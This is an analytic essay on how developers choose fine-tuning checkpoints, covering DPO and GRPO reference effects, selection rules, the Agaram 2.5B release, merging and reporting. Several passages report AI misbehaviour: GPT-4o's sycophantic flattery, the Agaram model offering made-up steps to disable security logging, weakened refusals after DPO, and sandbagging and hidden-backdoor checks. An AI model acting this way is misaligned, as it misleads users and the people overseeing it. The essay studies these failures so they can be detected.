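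The evidence on learning rates is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, and the alignment gap between it and the matching secure-code model fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if a lower learning rate works mainly by stopping the model from fitting the data so closely. In that case, an earlier checkpoint would have much the same effect, and neither would help much when the harmful behaviour develops together with the task skill, as it did with the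 medical advice.

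## When the chosen checkpoint is trained further

Developers of chat and reasoning models often train the selected checkpoint further. Its own scores then matter less than those of the model it becomes, so a checkpoint that scores slightly below its neighbours could still be the best one to continue from.

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. Some then add preference training, and many finish with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The fine-tuned checkpoint supplies the starting weights for the next stage, and often also serves as the reference model, a frozen copy used to limit how far the later model can move from it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) use the checkpoint in both roles, for preference training and for reinforcement learning.

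### The penalty for leaving the reference

In reinforcement learning with a reference model, training maximises the average of

reward − β × log(π(response) / π_ref(response)),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π_ref is the probability that the reference gives it. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. A larger β keeps them closer together.

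Suppose a correct solution receives a reward of 1 and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the reference checkpoint gives that solution a probability of 1 in 100, a later model that gives it a probability of one half receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 50, or 0.39. If the reference probability is 1 in a million, the penalty is 1.31, which is more than the reward. A checkpoint that has lost answer variety could therefore keep the later model limited to the same few solutions. Some developers set β to zero, which makes the checkpoint only a starting point.

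DPO (direct preference optimization), a common method of preference training, builds the reference into its loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (d − d_ref)).

Here d is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response, and d_ref is the same difference under the reference model. When training starts, d equals d_ref, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair, whichever checkpoint the developer chose.

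The result can still depend heavily on the checkpoint. If two checkpoints have d_ref of −5 and −1 for some pair, and training raises d by 3 for both, then with β at 0.1 both losses fall to 0.55. But the first model ends at −2 and still gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one, while the second ends at +2 and gives the preferred response the higher probability.

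### Lowest validation loss as a reference model

In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied which fine-tuned checkpoint works best as the starting point and reference model for preference training. They found that the choice substantially affects the final model, and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often does badly. They argue that this happens because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good responses, whereas preference training needs a model that can tell better responses from worse ones. Validation loss measures only imitation, because it is calculated without rejected responses.

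RewardRank instead selects a checkpoint by estimating how well it already agrees with the preference objective, without further training. On the recipe for Zephyr, an open seven-billion-parameter chat model, the selected reference checkpoint raised the length-corrected win rate by up to 67.6% compared with baselines. This increase is relative, so a win rate of 20% would rise to 33.5%, and typical gains may be much smaller. RewardRank has no trained predictor that could overfit, but a rule developed on a few recipes can still suit those recipes better than others.

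*Zephyr* (2023) reports that the best model came from one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by three of DPO. When supervised fine-tuning ran for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

If preference training has several stages, each choice of checkpoint affects the next. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that trains on several preference datasets in turn. After each dataset, it keeps the checkpoint that raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in the largest share of validation pairs. Training on the next dataset starts from that checkpoint and uses it as the reference. Because the criterion measures change from the current reference and uses ranking accuracy only to break ties, it could favour a checkpoint that still ranks many pairs wrongly,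 as in the example above.

### High fine-tuning scores before reinforcement learning

*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* covers the other common route, from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models on worked maths solutions, then trained them with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the average for that problem. They measured accuracy on seven maths benchmarks before and after GRPO.

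A high score after fine-tuning was a misleading guide to performance after reinforcement learning in two situations. The first was when data was repeated. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score kept rising through four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. Fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model substantially raised its score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterwards. The second was when models were trained on short solutions. They learned these quickly and scored well, but then gained much less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection.

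The researchers proposed two better predictors. One is validation loss, with a higher loss predicting a smaller gain. The other is pass@64, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. From n answers of which c are correct, the estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model that gets 4 of 256 answers right has a success rate of 1.6% on one attempt but a pass@64 of 69%. Reinforcement learning can build on such rare successes, which accuracy on a single attempt barely registers.

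To test the predictors, the researchers fitted a line on a random half of the fine-tuned models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half, repeating this 100 times. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²).

| Predictor | Llama, varied epochs and data size | Mistral, varied epochs and data size | Llama, varied choice of data | Mistral, varied choice of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
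| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Validation loss | 0.88 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Validation loss has no entry in the last two columns because each choice of training data had its own kind of validation example, so the losses were not comparable. Its lead over pass@64 on Mistral is uncertain because results varied by about 0.3 between splits.

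Accuracy also predicted the final score, but less well. Its rank correlation with that score was between 0.69 and 0.78, compared with 0.90 or more for the new predictors. These correlations were measured on held-out models, but each came from the same base model and the same reinforcement-learning task as those used to fit the line. The researchers also left Qwen3 out of the tests because its final scores were nearly the same whatever the fine-tuning, leaving little to predict.

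Low validation loss is a good sign in this study, while *Select Before Use* found that the lowest-loss checkpoint is often a poor choice. These findings can both be true, since much of the correlation may come from the difference between badly trained models and good ones, as in O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of separate runs. The model with the lowest loss therefore need not be the best. The two studies also concern different kinds of later training, and only preference training depends directly on how the checkpoint ranks rejected responses.

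The link between the two stages was even weaker in a smaller study, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), which found no significant correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO. All the fine-tuned models still beat one trained by GRPO alone. Fine-tuning on even eight corrupted examples that taught only the form of an answer helped.

### Later checkpoints that trained badly

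The comparisons in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* vary both the amount of data and the number of epochs. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, varied only the length of fine-tuning, which is closer to checkpoint selection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on programming problems with three seeds, took checkpoints at five points, and trained each checkpoint for the same 400 steps of GRPO with β set to zero. All the scores below are from 40 test problems.

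| Epochs | One attempt, before GRPO | Ten attempts, best score during GRPO | Ten attempts, after GRPO, fuller evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

A developer selecting by accuracy would have kept the last checkpoint, which turned out worst on both measures. How much worse it was is much less certain. Aphale and Liu emphasise the fall from 80.6% to 48.1%, based on 20 answers per problem. In the fuller evaluation, with 128 answers per problem, the first and last checkpoints differ by only 4.4 points, and the best checkpoint is at 1.9 epochs.

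Their explanation starts from how GRPO learns. If all g answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, none is above average and the group teaches the model nothing. With a success rate of p, the chance of that is

p^g + (1 − p)^g.

With groups of eight, 19% would be uninformative at the last checkpoint's initial success rate of 18.7%. In one run, the success rate fell to 2% during GRPO, and at that rate 85% of groups would be uninformative. These figures assume that all problems are equally hard. In practice, some are easy and others are too hard for the model to solve, so the true shares are probably higher.

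DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained the same way, solved 35% to 41% of problems in one attempt before GRPO. All four checkpoints improved slightly after GRPO, and the one that started with the lowest accuracy finished lowest. Longer fine-tuning therefore seems riskiest when the model rarely succeeds at the new task.

Aphale and Liu suggest screening checkpoints by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Lower entropy was linked to worse results (a rank correlation of 0.69), but higher accuracy was linked to worse results slightly more strongly (−0.75). They set the warning threshold using the same Qwen checkpoints they applied it to. It flagged the checkpoint at 1.9 epochs, which was the best in the fuller evaluation, and passed the one at 3.8, which was the second worst. None of the average entropies on DeepSeek triggered a warning, but no DeepSeek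 checkpoint failed, so this tests only for false alarms.

Restoring entropy didn't help either. A smoothed version of the last Qwen checkpoint solved 60% of problems on one attempt before GRPO, but its best score in ten attempts during GRPO was only 21.4%. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 also failed to rescue the last checkpoint, although Aphale and Liu tried only that value and one seed.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, found a similar problem in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that learned to run code while solving maths problems. They started reinforcement learning from the checkpoints at epochs 1, 8 and 16. Epoch 16 had higher single-attempt accuracy than epoch 8, but training succeeded only from epoch 8 and collapsed from the other two. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and response length, but they base this on only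 these three checkpoints and did not test the rule on a separate set of models.

Pass@64 worked well in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* but would have helped less in choosing among the Qwen coding model's five checkpoints, which all scored between 89.7% and 93.2%. It also takes a lot of compute, since at 256 answers per problem, MATH-500 alone requires 128,000 answers for each checkpoint.

Instead of choosing between checkpoints, one can change the fine-tuning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to solution steps that the model is likely to use in its own attempts, and reports stronger models after reinforcement learning on logic puzzles and maths.

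### Testing the weights around a checkpoint

A developer could also add small random changes to each checkpoint's weights, rerun the usual tests and compare how far the scores drop. Further training will change the weights, so a checkpoint that keeps its abilities after small random changes might also keep them during the next stage.

Some evidence from pretraining supports this. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tested three ways of steering training towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. All three improved results after post-training, though the models had only 20 to 150 million parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) found that random changes to a large pretrained model quite often improve it on a particular task, and that this happens more often in larger models. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt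 others, so a test of robustness to noise should cover more than the target task.

The learning rate might be a simpler way to predict how perturbing a checkpoint affects later training. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) perturbed ten checkpoints of one pretraining run and measured how far the training updates then diverged. The learning rate at each checkpoint correlated with that divergence at 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the study's own sensitivity score. Adding the score to the learning rate and update size reduced the error in predicting growth on held-out checkpoints by 14.5%, with an interval from −3.3% to 30.7%. None of these three studies used perturbation to choose a fine-tuned checkpoint.

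Pretraining studies also suggest measuring directly how a checkpoint responds to further training. *No Second Run* (2026) fine-tuned each pretraining checkpoint on increasing amounts of data and estimated both its initial score and its rate of improvement, because scores before fine-tuning did not reveal all the differences between checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave two pretraining checkpoints the same maths training, after which the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA and the later one 29.8%.

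### Equal scores, different losses of refusal

Only Lu and colleagues deliberately matched scores before further training. Aphale and Liu's checkpoints scored within 3.6 points of each other on one attempt, but their argument relied partly on the differences. *Select Before Use* compares selection rules, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* compares models whose scores differ.

Lu and colleagues made several copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained each on another 500 million tokens. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All the copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, these two models scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction-following and general ability, with the safety model refusing slightly less.

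The same DPO training on ordinary preference data then weakened refusals in both models. The web model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points and the safety model's by 24.0, a difference of 8.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. GRPO on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar gap. Both models reached about 59% on the task, but the web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety model's by 6.1. The researchers identified refusals by key phrases, and a separate classifier agreed on 97% to 99% of answers.

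This is good evidence that models with matched scores can respond differently to later training. It is less clear that the safety model was safer, because it also refused harmless requests more often, and a classifier of harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two models.

The models also differed in pretraining, whereas checkpoints from one fine-tuning run share the same pretraining. Even the pretraining effect faded when the extra text was a smaller share of the total. The gap after DPO was 9.1 points for copies made after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion.

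## Choosing and reporting a checkpoint with behaviour in view

A developer who wants a checkpoint to both behave and score well has to decide how to combine the two kinds of score. Adding behavioural scores to the average would let a gain in accuracy cancel a drop in refusals. The developer can instead set a limit on one measure and maximise another, or judge each checkpoint by its weakest result.

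### Rules that use more than one measure

Suppose a run produces five checkpoints for a model whose users write in four languages. For each checkpoint, the developer measures validation perplexity and accuracy, the share of 200 harmful requests it refuses, and accuracy in its worst language. The figures are invented.

| Epoch | Perplexity | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy in weakest language |
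|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 70.0% | 97% | 66% |
| 2 | 1.40 | 73.0% | 93% | 61% |
| 3 | 1.48 | 74.5% | 88% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 75.0% | 92% | 64% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 75.5% | 89% | 60% |

Selecting by perplexity alone gives epoch 2, and selecting by accuracy alone gives epoch 5, which is also the final checkpoint.

Ruan and colleagues recommend combining these criteria by keeping the most accurate checkpoint within a range of validation perplexity. If the range extends 10% above the lowest perplexity, the limit is 1.54. Epochs 1, 2 and 3 qualify, and epoch 3 is the most accurate. But they don't say how wide the range should be. A 5% range would give epoch 2 and a 25% range would give epoch 4, so a developer who tries several widths is choosing the checkpoint by hand.

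The epoch 3 checkpoint also refuses the fewest harmful requests in the table. A perplexity limit does not directly prevent this, because the developer computes perplexity on task answers, not on harmful requests. In Ruan and colleagues' own run, accuracy on unfamiliar problems began to fall before perplexity reached its minimum, so the limit could have prevented only the later part of that fall.

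A developer can instead set a limit on behaviour, such as requiring the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests. Epochs 1, 2 and 4 meet this requirement, and epoch 4 is the most accurate of the three. The developer would also need to limit how many harmless requests the model refuses.

Sampling error makes the 90% limit less strict than it looks. With 200 prompts, epoch 4's refusal rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so its true rate could easily be below 90%. The developer could require the whole 95% interval to lie above the limit, but then only epoch 1 would pass, and choosing it would lower accuracy by 5 points. A larger behavioural test can reduce this loss. With 500 prompts and the same refusal rates, epoch 2 would also pass, and choosing it would lower accuracy by only 2 points.

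The worst-group rule keeps the checkpoint with the highest score in its weakest group, which here is epoch 1 with 66%. This makes sense if failing the speakers of one language would be worse than a small loss for everyone. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be below that group's true accuracy. With 100 questions in each of four languages and a true accuracy of 70% in all of them, the lowest score would average about 65%. Epoch 1's result is therefore consistent with no difference between languages, but the 16.5-point gap at epoch 3 is too large to be mostly chance.

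These five rules give five different checkpoints because I chose the figures to separate them. In a real run, several rules would often agree.

### Agaram 2.5B and the limits nobody met

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a real attempt to select a checkpoint using limits fixed in advance. They built a small model for conversation in Tamil and English and released it in October 2026. Before running the pilots for the final fine-tuning run, they decided that a checkpoint would be eligible only if it met these conditions:

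- Its translation scores in both directions were no more than 1 point below those of an earlier version, which the public had tried in a preview.
- It made no mistakes on 15 questions about its own identity or on 10 messages from people in distress.
- Its score for using tools was no lower than the preview version's.

They would then take the earliest eligible checkpoint within 2 points of the best chat score. That score was the percentage of 100 prompts on which an LLM judge found the reply usable, averaged over three passes.

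| Step | Chat score | Limits failed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and distress |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity and distress |
| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 | 46.0 | One identity question |
| 800 | 42.0 | The same question |
| 900 | 45.3 | The same question |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | The same question |
| 1,029 (final) | 42.7 | The same question |

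No checkpoint was eligible. From step 700 onwards, every checkpoint failed the same question by accepting a user's false claim that the model had earlier said it was Gemma, a Google model. Kumaresan and colleagues waived this question and chose step 700, which had the best chat score of those remaining. The released model still has the fault, which they list among its limitations.

The limits affected the choice, since selecting by chat score alone would have given step 200. It is less clear that step 700 was better at chat than its neighbours. If the verdicts on any two checkpoints differed on a fifth of the prompts, the scores of ten equally good checkpoints would typically span about 10 points, and these span 9.6. The judge was also inconsistent. When it rated the preview version's replies to another 100 prompts twice, it judged 57 usable in one pass and 46 in the next.

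Requiring a perfect score on a short test can reject a good checkpoint or pass a bad one. A checkpoint that answers each identity question correctly 95% of the time has only a 46% chance of getting all 15 right. One that mishandles a tenth of messages from people in distress has a 35% chance of passing the test on such messages. Chance doesn't explain the waived failure, though, because five checkpoints in a row got the same question wrong.

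The rule also set no limit on compliance with harmful requests. When a user wanted to disable security logging on a work laptop to take files, the released model agreed and listed made-up steps, although the training data included refusals written for this scenario. With a limit, the developers might not have found a better checkpoint in the run, but they would have had to consider the problem when choosing one.

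Kumaresan and colleagues next compared step 700 with two earlier models on 100 prompts they had kept sealed until they settled on that checkpoint. They reported net preference, the percentage of judgements favouring step 700 minus the percentage favouring its opponent. Step 700 scored +30 points [+14.5, +45.0] against the preview version, but only +3 [−12.5, +18.5] against a model from an earlier three-epoch run. Their rule required a clear win over both, but they released step 700 anyway and disclosed this as one of five departures from their plans.

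Both exceptions made release easier. They may still have been right, since a clumsy answer about Gemma may matter less than better conversation. But developers are likely to judge a failure more leniently once they know it would block a release. It would help to decide beforehand what to do if no checkpoint passes, such as training again or accepting failures only on certain tests.

Earlier in the project, a translation limit had ruled out the three-epoch run itself. Validation loss was lowest at epoch 1 and the chat score was highest at epoch 3, but the English-to-Tamil translation score was more than 3 points below the preview version's at every epoch. By epoch 3 it had fallen to 47.6, compared with 54.3 for the preview version. An average over chat, tools and translation could have hidden some of that drop.

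The preview version was one of two checkpoints from a very short run, and their scores differed by at most 0.2 points on every general benchmark. When asked for an anonymous threat, the later checkpoint offered to write one. The developers kept the earlier checkpoint, partly because of this reply and partly because it did better on chat and on a test of instruction-following. However, a single reply is very weak evidence that the two checkpoints generally behaved differently.

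### Merging checkpoints

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several. Wang and colleagues did this with neighbouring pretraining checkpoints to smooth out fluctuations. Ruan and colleagues merged two distant ones, from epochs 3 and 10 of their maths run, hoping to combine the earlier checkpoint's variety with the later one's accuracy on familiar problems. If θ stands for a model's weights, and Δ₃ and Δ₁₀ for the changes from the base model by each epoch, then

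θ(merged) = θ(base) + ½(Δ₃ + Δ₁₀).

This equals ½(θ₃ + θ₁₀), the plain average of the two checkpoints. The merged model takes no more memory or computation to run than either checkpoint.

| Model | GSM8K | Out-of-distribution average, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3 | 75.6% | 60.2% |
| Epoch 10 | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| Merged | 78.5% | 61.4% |

The merged model scored higher than both parents on each measure. On GSM8K, it led epoch 10 by 2.1 points, which is close to the paired margin of error of 1.7 to 2.4 points. Its 2.9-point lead over epoch 3 is more convincing. On MATH, it scored 31.4%, while both parents scored about 29%.

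On the unfamiliar benchmarks, most of the merged model's lead over epoch 3 came from Minerva, where it led by 4.2 points. Its average lead on the other five was 0.6 points. The merged model beat both parents on four of the six benchmarks, tied with epoch 3 on one and was 0.2 points behind it on the other. The result comes from one run, so it doesn't show how reliably merging helps.

The merged model also did well when allowed ten attempts at each problem, which suggests that it kept a useful variety of solutions. Ruan and colleagues don't report its robustness to an added opening sentence, its calibration or its resistance to privacy attacks, although they found that its parent models differed on all three. They didn't test any of these models for refusals or social bias.

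A merged model's behaviour may not fall halfway between its parents'. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. One checkpoint gives two harmful requests scores of 3 and −1, and another gives them −1 and 3, so each checkpoint refuses one request. If merging averages the scores, both become 1 and the merged model refuses both requests. If the scores were instead −3 and 1 from one checkpoint and 1 and −3 from the other, the merged model would refuse neither. Real networks are not this simple, so developers need to test the merged model's behaviour separately.

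Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, include a partial test of this kind. They merged LoRA checkpoints and gave more weight to those with lower training loss. In the simplest version, each weight is

w(i) = (1/loss(i)) / Σ(1/loss(j)),

so checkpoints with losses of 0.5 and 0.4 would get weights of 0.44 and 0.56. Further settings can increase the difference.

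They applied the method to a two-billion-parameter Gemma model after preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best merged model beat the final checkpoint by 0.99% on an average of TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a test involving toxic statements about social groups. But they tried many combinations of checkpoints and weights and kept the ones that did best on these same benchmarks, so selection could account for much of such a small gain. The average could also hide a loss on one of the two tests.

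There is a technical difficulty with merging LoRA checkpoints. Each stores its correction as a product of two small matrices, BA. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately doesn't give the average of the products. The two results differ by

¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂).

This is tiny for neighbouring checkpoints but may matter for distant ones, so a developer should say which kind of average they used.

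Changing the training loss could make the choice of checkpoint matter less. Ruan and colleagues multiplied each token's loss by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 95% then counts for a twentieth of its usual loss, which weakens the push towards over-memorization. The average score on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 60.2% at epoch 3 to 60.9% at epoch 10, whereas with the usual loss it fell by 2.1 points. Merging these two checkpoints raised the average to 62.5%, the best result in the study.

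### What selection does to a behavioural test

Using the same test items to choose a checkpoint and to report its scores also inflates results on tests of refusals and bias. The inflation is usually much smaller than if the developer had trained the model to pass the test.

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) explains why with a simple example. Suppose that 90% of a developer's training methods produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones. The developer tries methods at random, discards every model that fails and keeps the first that passes. The chance that this model is aligned is

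(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Now suppose the developer adds to the training loss a penalty for failing the test. In the example, every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so training can remove the signs of misalignment with a tiny change to the weights. The chance of getting an aligned model would then probably stay near 10%. The essay concludes that developers should use such a test for validation but not for training.

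The benefit depends on the quality of the test and on how many of the methods work. If 1% of them give aligned models, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to only about 2%. One commenter on the essay points out that the methods may succeed or fail together, so trying more of them might not help much. Another argues that training on a test is sometimes worthwhile, because its value depends on how it changes both the share of aligned models and the share of misaligned models that pass.

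The problem of shared success and failure is worse for checkpoints, because they come from a single run. Suppose the run has a 10% chance of being good throughout and a 90% chance of being bad throughout, and that the test makes independent errors on ten checkpoints. At least one checkpoint from a bad run will pass 65% of the time. A developer who accepts any checkpoint that passes would then have only about a 15% chance of getting a good one:

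0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65) ≈ 15%.

If the test makes the same error on all ten checkpoints, trying more of them leaves the chance at 50%. Real cases probably fall between these two cases. Passing one test chosen in advance is therefore better evidence than being the one checkpoint in ten that passed.

Selecting one of ten checkpoints can use at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information from the test. Training can use far more, since it adjusts millions or billions of weights over many steps. But twenty such selections could use up to 66 bits. Repeated selection does the most harm on small tests, as Hu and Tang found when they repeatedly selected prompts on the same few questions.

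This reuse can build up quickly. In the Agaram project, Kumaresan and colleagues used their first set of 100 chat prompts in five decisions about which models to keep, and wrote training examples in response to failures on it. They therefore stopped treating the set as an independent test.

They also trained on scenarios that resembled their short behavioural tests. After this training, 7 out of 10 replies to people in distress included a helpline, up from 0. On 50 everyday prompts that had not influenced the training, the average number of usable replies hardly changed, from 21.0 to 22.3. The improvement on the targeted test was therefore no evidence of better conversation in general. The everyday prompts covered different situations, so their results don't show that the helpline training failed.

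Developers can limit the damage by using some behavioural tests to choose a checkpoint and keeping others for a single final check. If the checkpoint fails and the developer chooses another, those held-back tests have become part of the selection, and the next final check needs new prompts. The sealed prompts in the Agaram project worked well as a final check for the first comparison. Kumaresan and colleagues describe their two later uses of the same prompts as exploratory.

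Even unused tests can miss a problem. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave only in narrow circumstances, such as when a user asked for a fish recipe. They argue that no fixed set of tests can reliably find such behaviour. They instead trained a small LoRA module that makes the model describe what it has learned. This method detected all seven implanted behaviours but also produced some false reports. The module must be trained separately for each fine-tuned model, so the method may be more practical for checking one selected checkpoint than for comparing thirty.

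### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also have to decide what to do when their measurements look good but testers have doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case, involving an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

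Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

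The user trial may have been a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also looks at these ratings in its user trials. If people tend to approve of agreeable answers, a model trained to win approval will do well in the trial because it is too agreeable, which is the fault the trial needed to detect. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that the new reward probably contributed to the problem.

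OpenAI was comparing the update with the version already in use, not choosing between checkpoints of one run. The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The case gives no evidence of how often neighbouring checkpoints differ in sycophancy, but it shows that a developer can get a release decision wrong by trusting aggregate results over a behavioural concern.

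OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy. A developer choosing a checkpoint could similarly have testers compare the leading candidates without knowing their scores. If the testers raise a concern that no existing test covers, the developer can write new prompts to check it before choosing.

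### What to report

Readers of a model report can't judge the effect of selection unless they know what the developer chose from and how. The Agaram report provides most of this information:

| What to state | Agaram 2.5B |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Ten checkpoints from a run of 1,029 steps |
| Criterion | Four limits, then the chat score; one identity question waived |
| Selection data | 100 chat prompts, 500 sentence pairs in each translation direction, 50 tool cases, 25 identity and distress items |
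| Comparison with the final checkpoint | No clear preference on 100 prompts; net preference between −18.5 and +7.0 |
| Separate behavioural results | Examples of failures, but no refusal rate with an interval |
| Version tested | Step 700 at full precision, with a small check of compressed files |

The list of candidates should include any pilot runs and seeds that the developer compared. Kumaresan and colleagues' final run continued one of two pilots that differed only in their seed. That pilot had scored 42.7 on the same chat prompts, and the other had scored 36.7. Luck may therefore have affected the result before they compared the ten checkpoints.

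Comparing the selected checkpoint with the final one shows whether selection helped, because keeping the final checkpoint takes no extra work. For Agaram, the interval slightly favours the final checkpoint but is also consistent with a small advantage for step 700. Chang and colleagues likewise found almost no average gain in accuracy over the final checkpoint. A developer who selects for a behaviour should compare the selected and final checkpoints on that behaviour.

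Behavioural results are most useful when a report gives each one separately, with an interval. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for tests of implied meaning. Their best eight-billion-parameter model scores 80.5% on one benchmark, with a standard error of 3.0 points, and the standard error on another benchmark is about half as large. An average would hide that difference in precision. A comparison of two checkpoints would be more useful still if it included the interval for the paired difference and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

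It also helps to say how each test influenced the model. Kumaresan and colleagues distinguish tests whose failures led to new training data, tests they used to choose between models, and tests that served neither purpose. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had built after training. Those evaluations can't have influenced the training, but a developer could still use such tests to choose between finished candidates.

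Large developers' system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, sometimes include results from more than one version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers a wide range of safety evaluations. A passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* describes a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a version trained only to be helpful. Another model graded the transcripts, and researchers who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

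Including earlier snapshots can reveal problems that appear or disappear during training, but it leaves fewer transcripts from the released model. If all 1,000 transcripts had come from the released model, finding no cases would suggest a rate below about 0.3%, assuming that the reviewers caught every case. If only 250 had, the limit would be about 1.2%. Readers therefore need to know how many transcripts came from each snapshot.

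In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. A reader who compares the new model's score with an old model's score from an earlier card could also mistake a difference between snapshots of the old model for progress.

A report should give the settings next to each result, because a model's behaviour can depend on them as well as on its weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and capability at the highest. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but the safety scores don't show how the model behaves when it reasons for longer.

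Developers may also compress a checkpoint after testing it. Kumaresan and colleagues compared compressed files of Agaram with the full-precision model on eight prompts. The 8-bit file gave the same reply as the full-precision model on five prompts, and the 4-bit file on none. When asked how many slippers make a pair, the full-precision model answered 2 and the 4-bit version answered 12. The researchers recommend the 8-bit file or a larger one.
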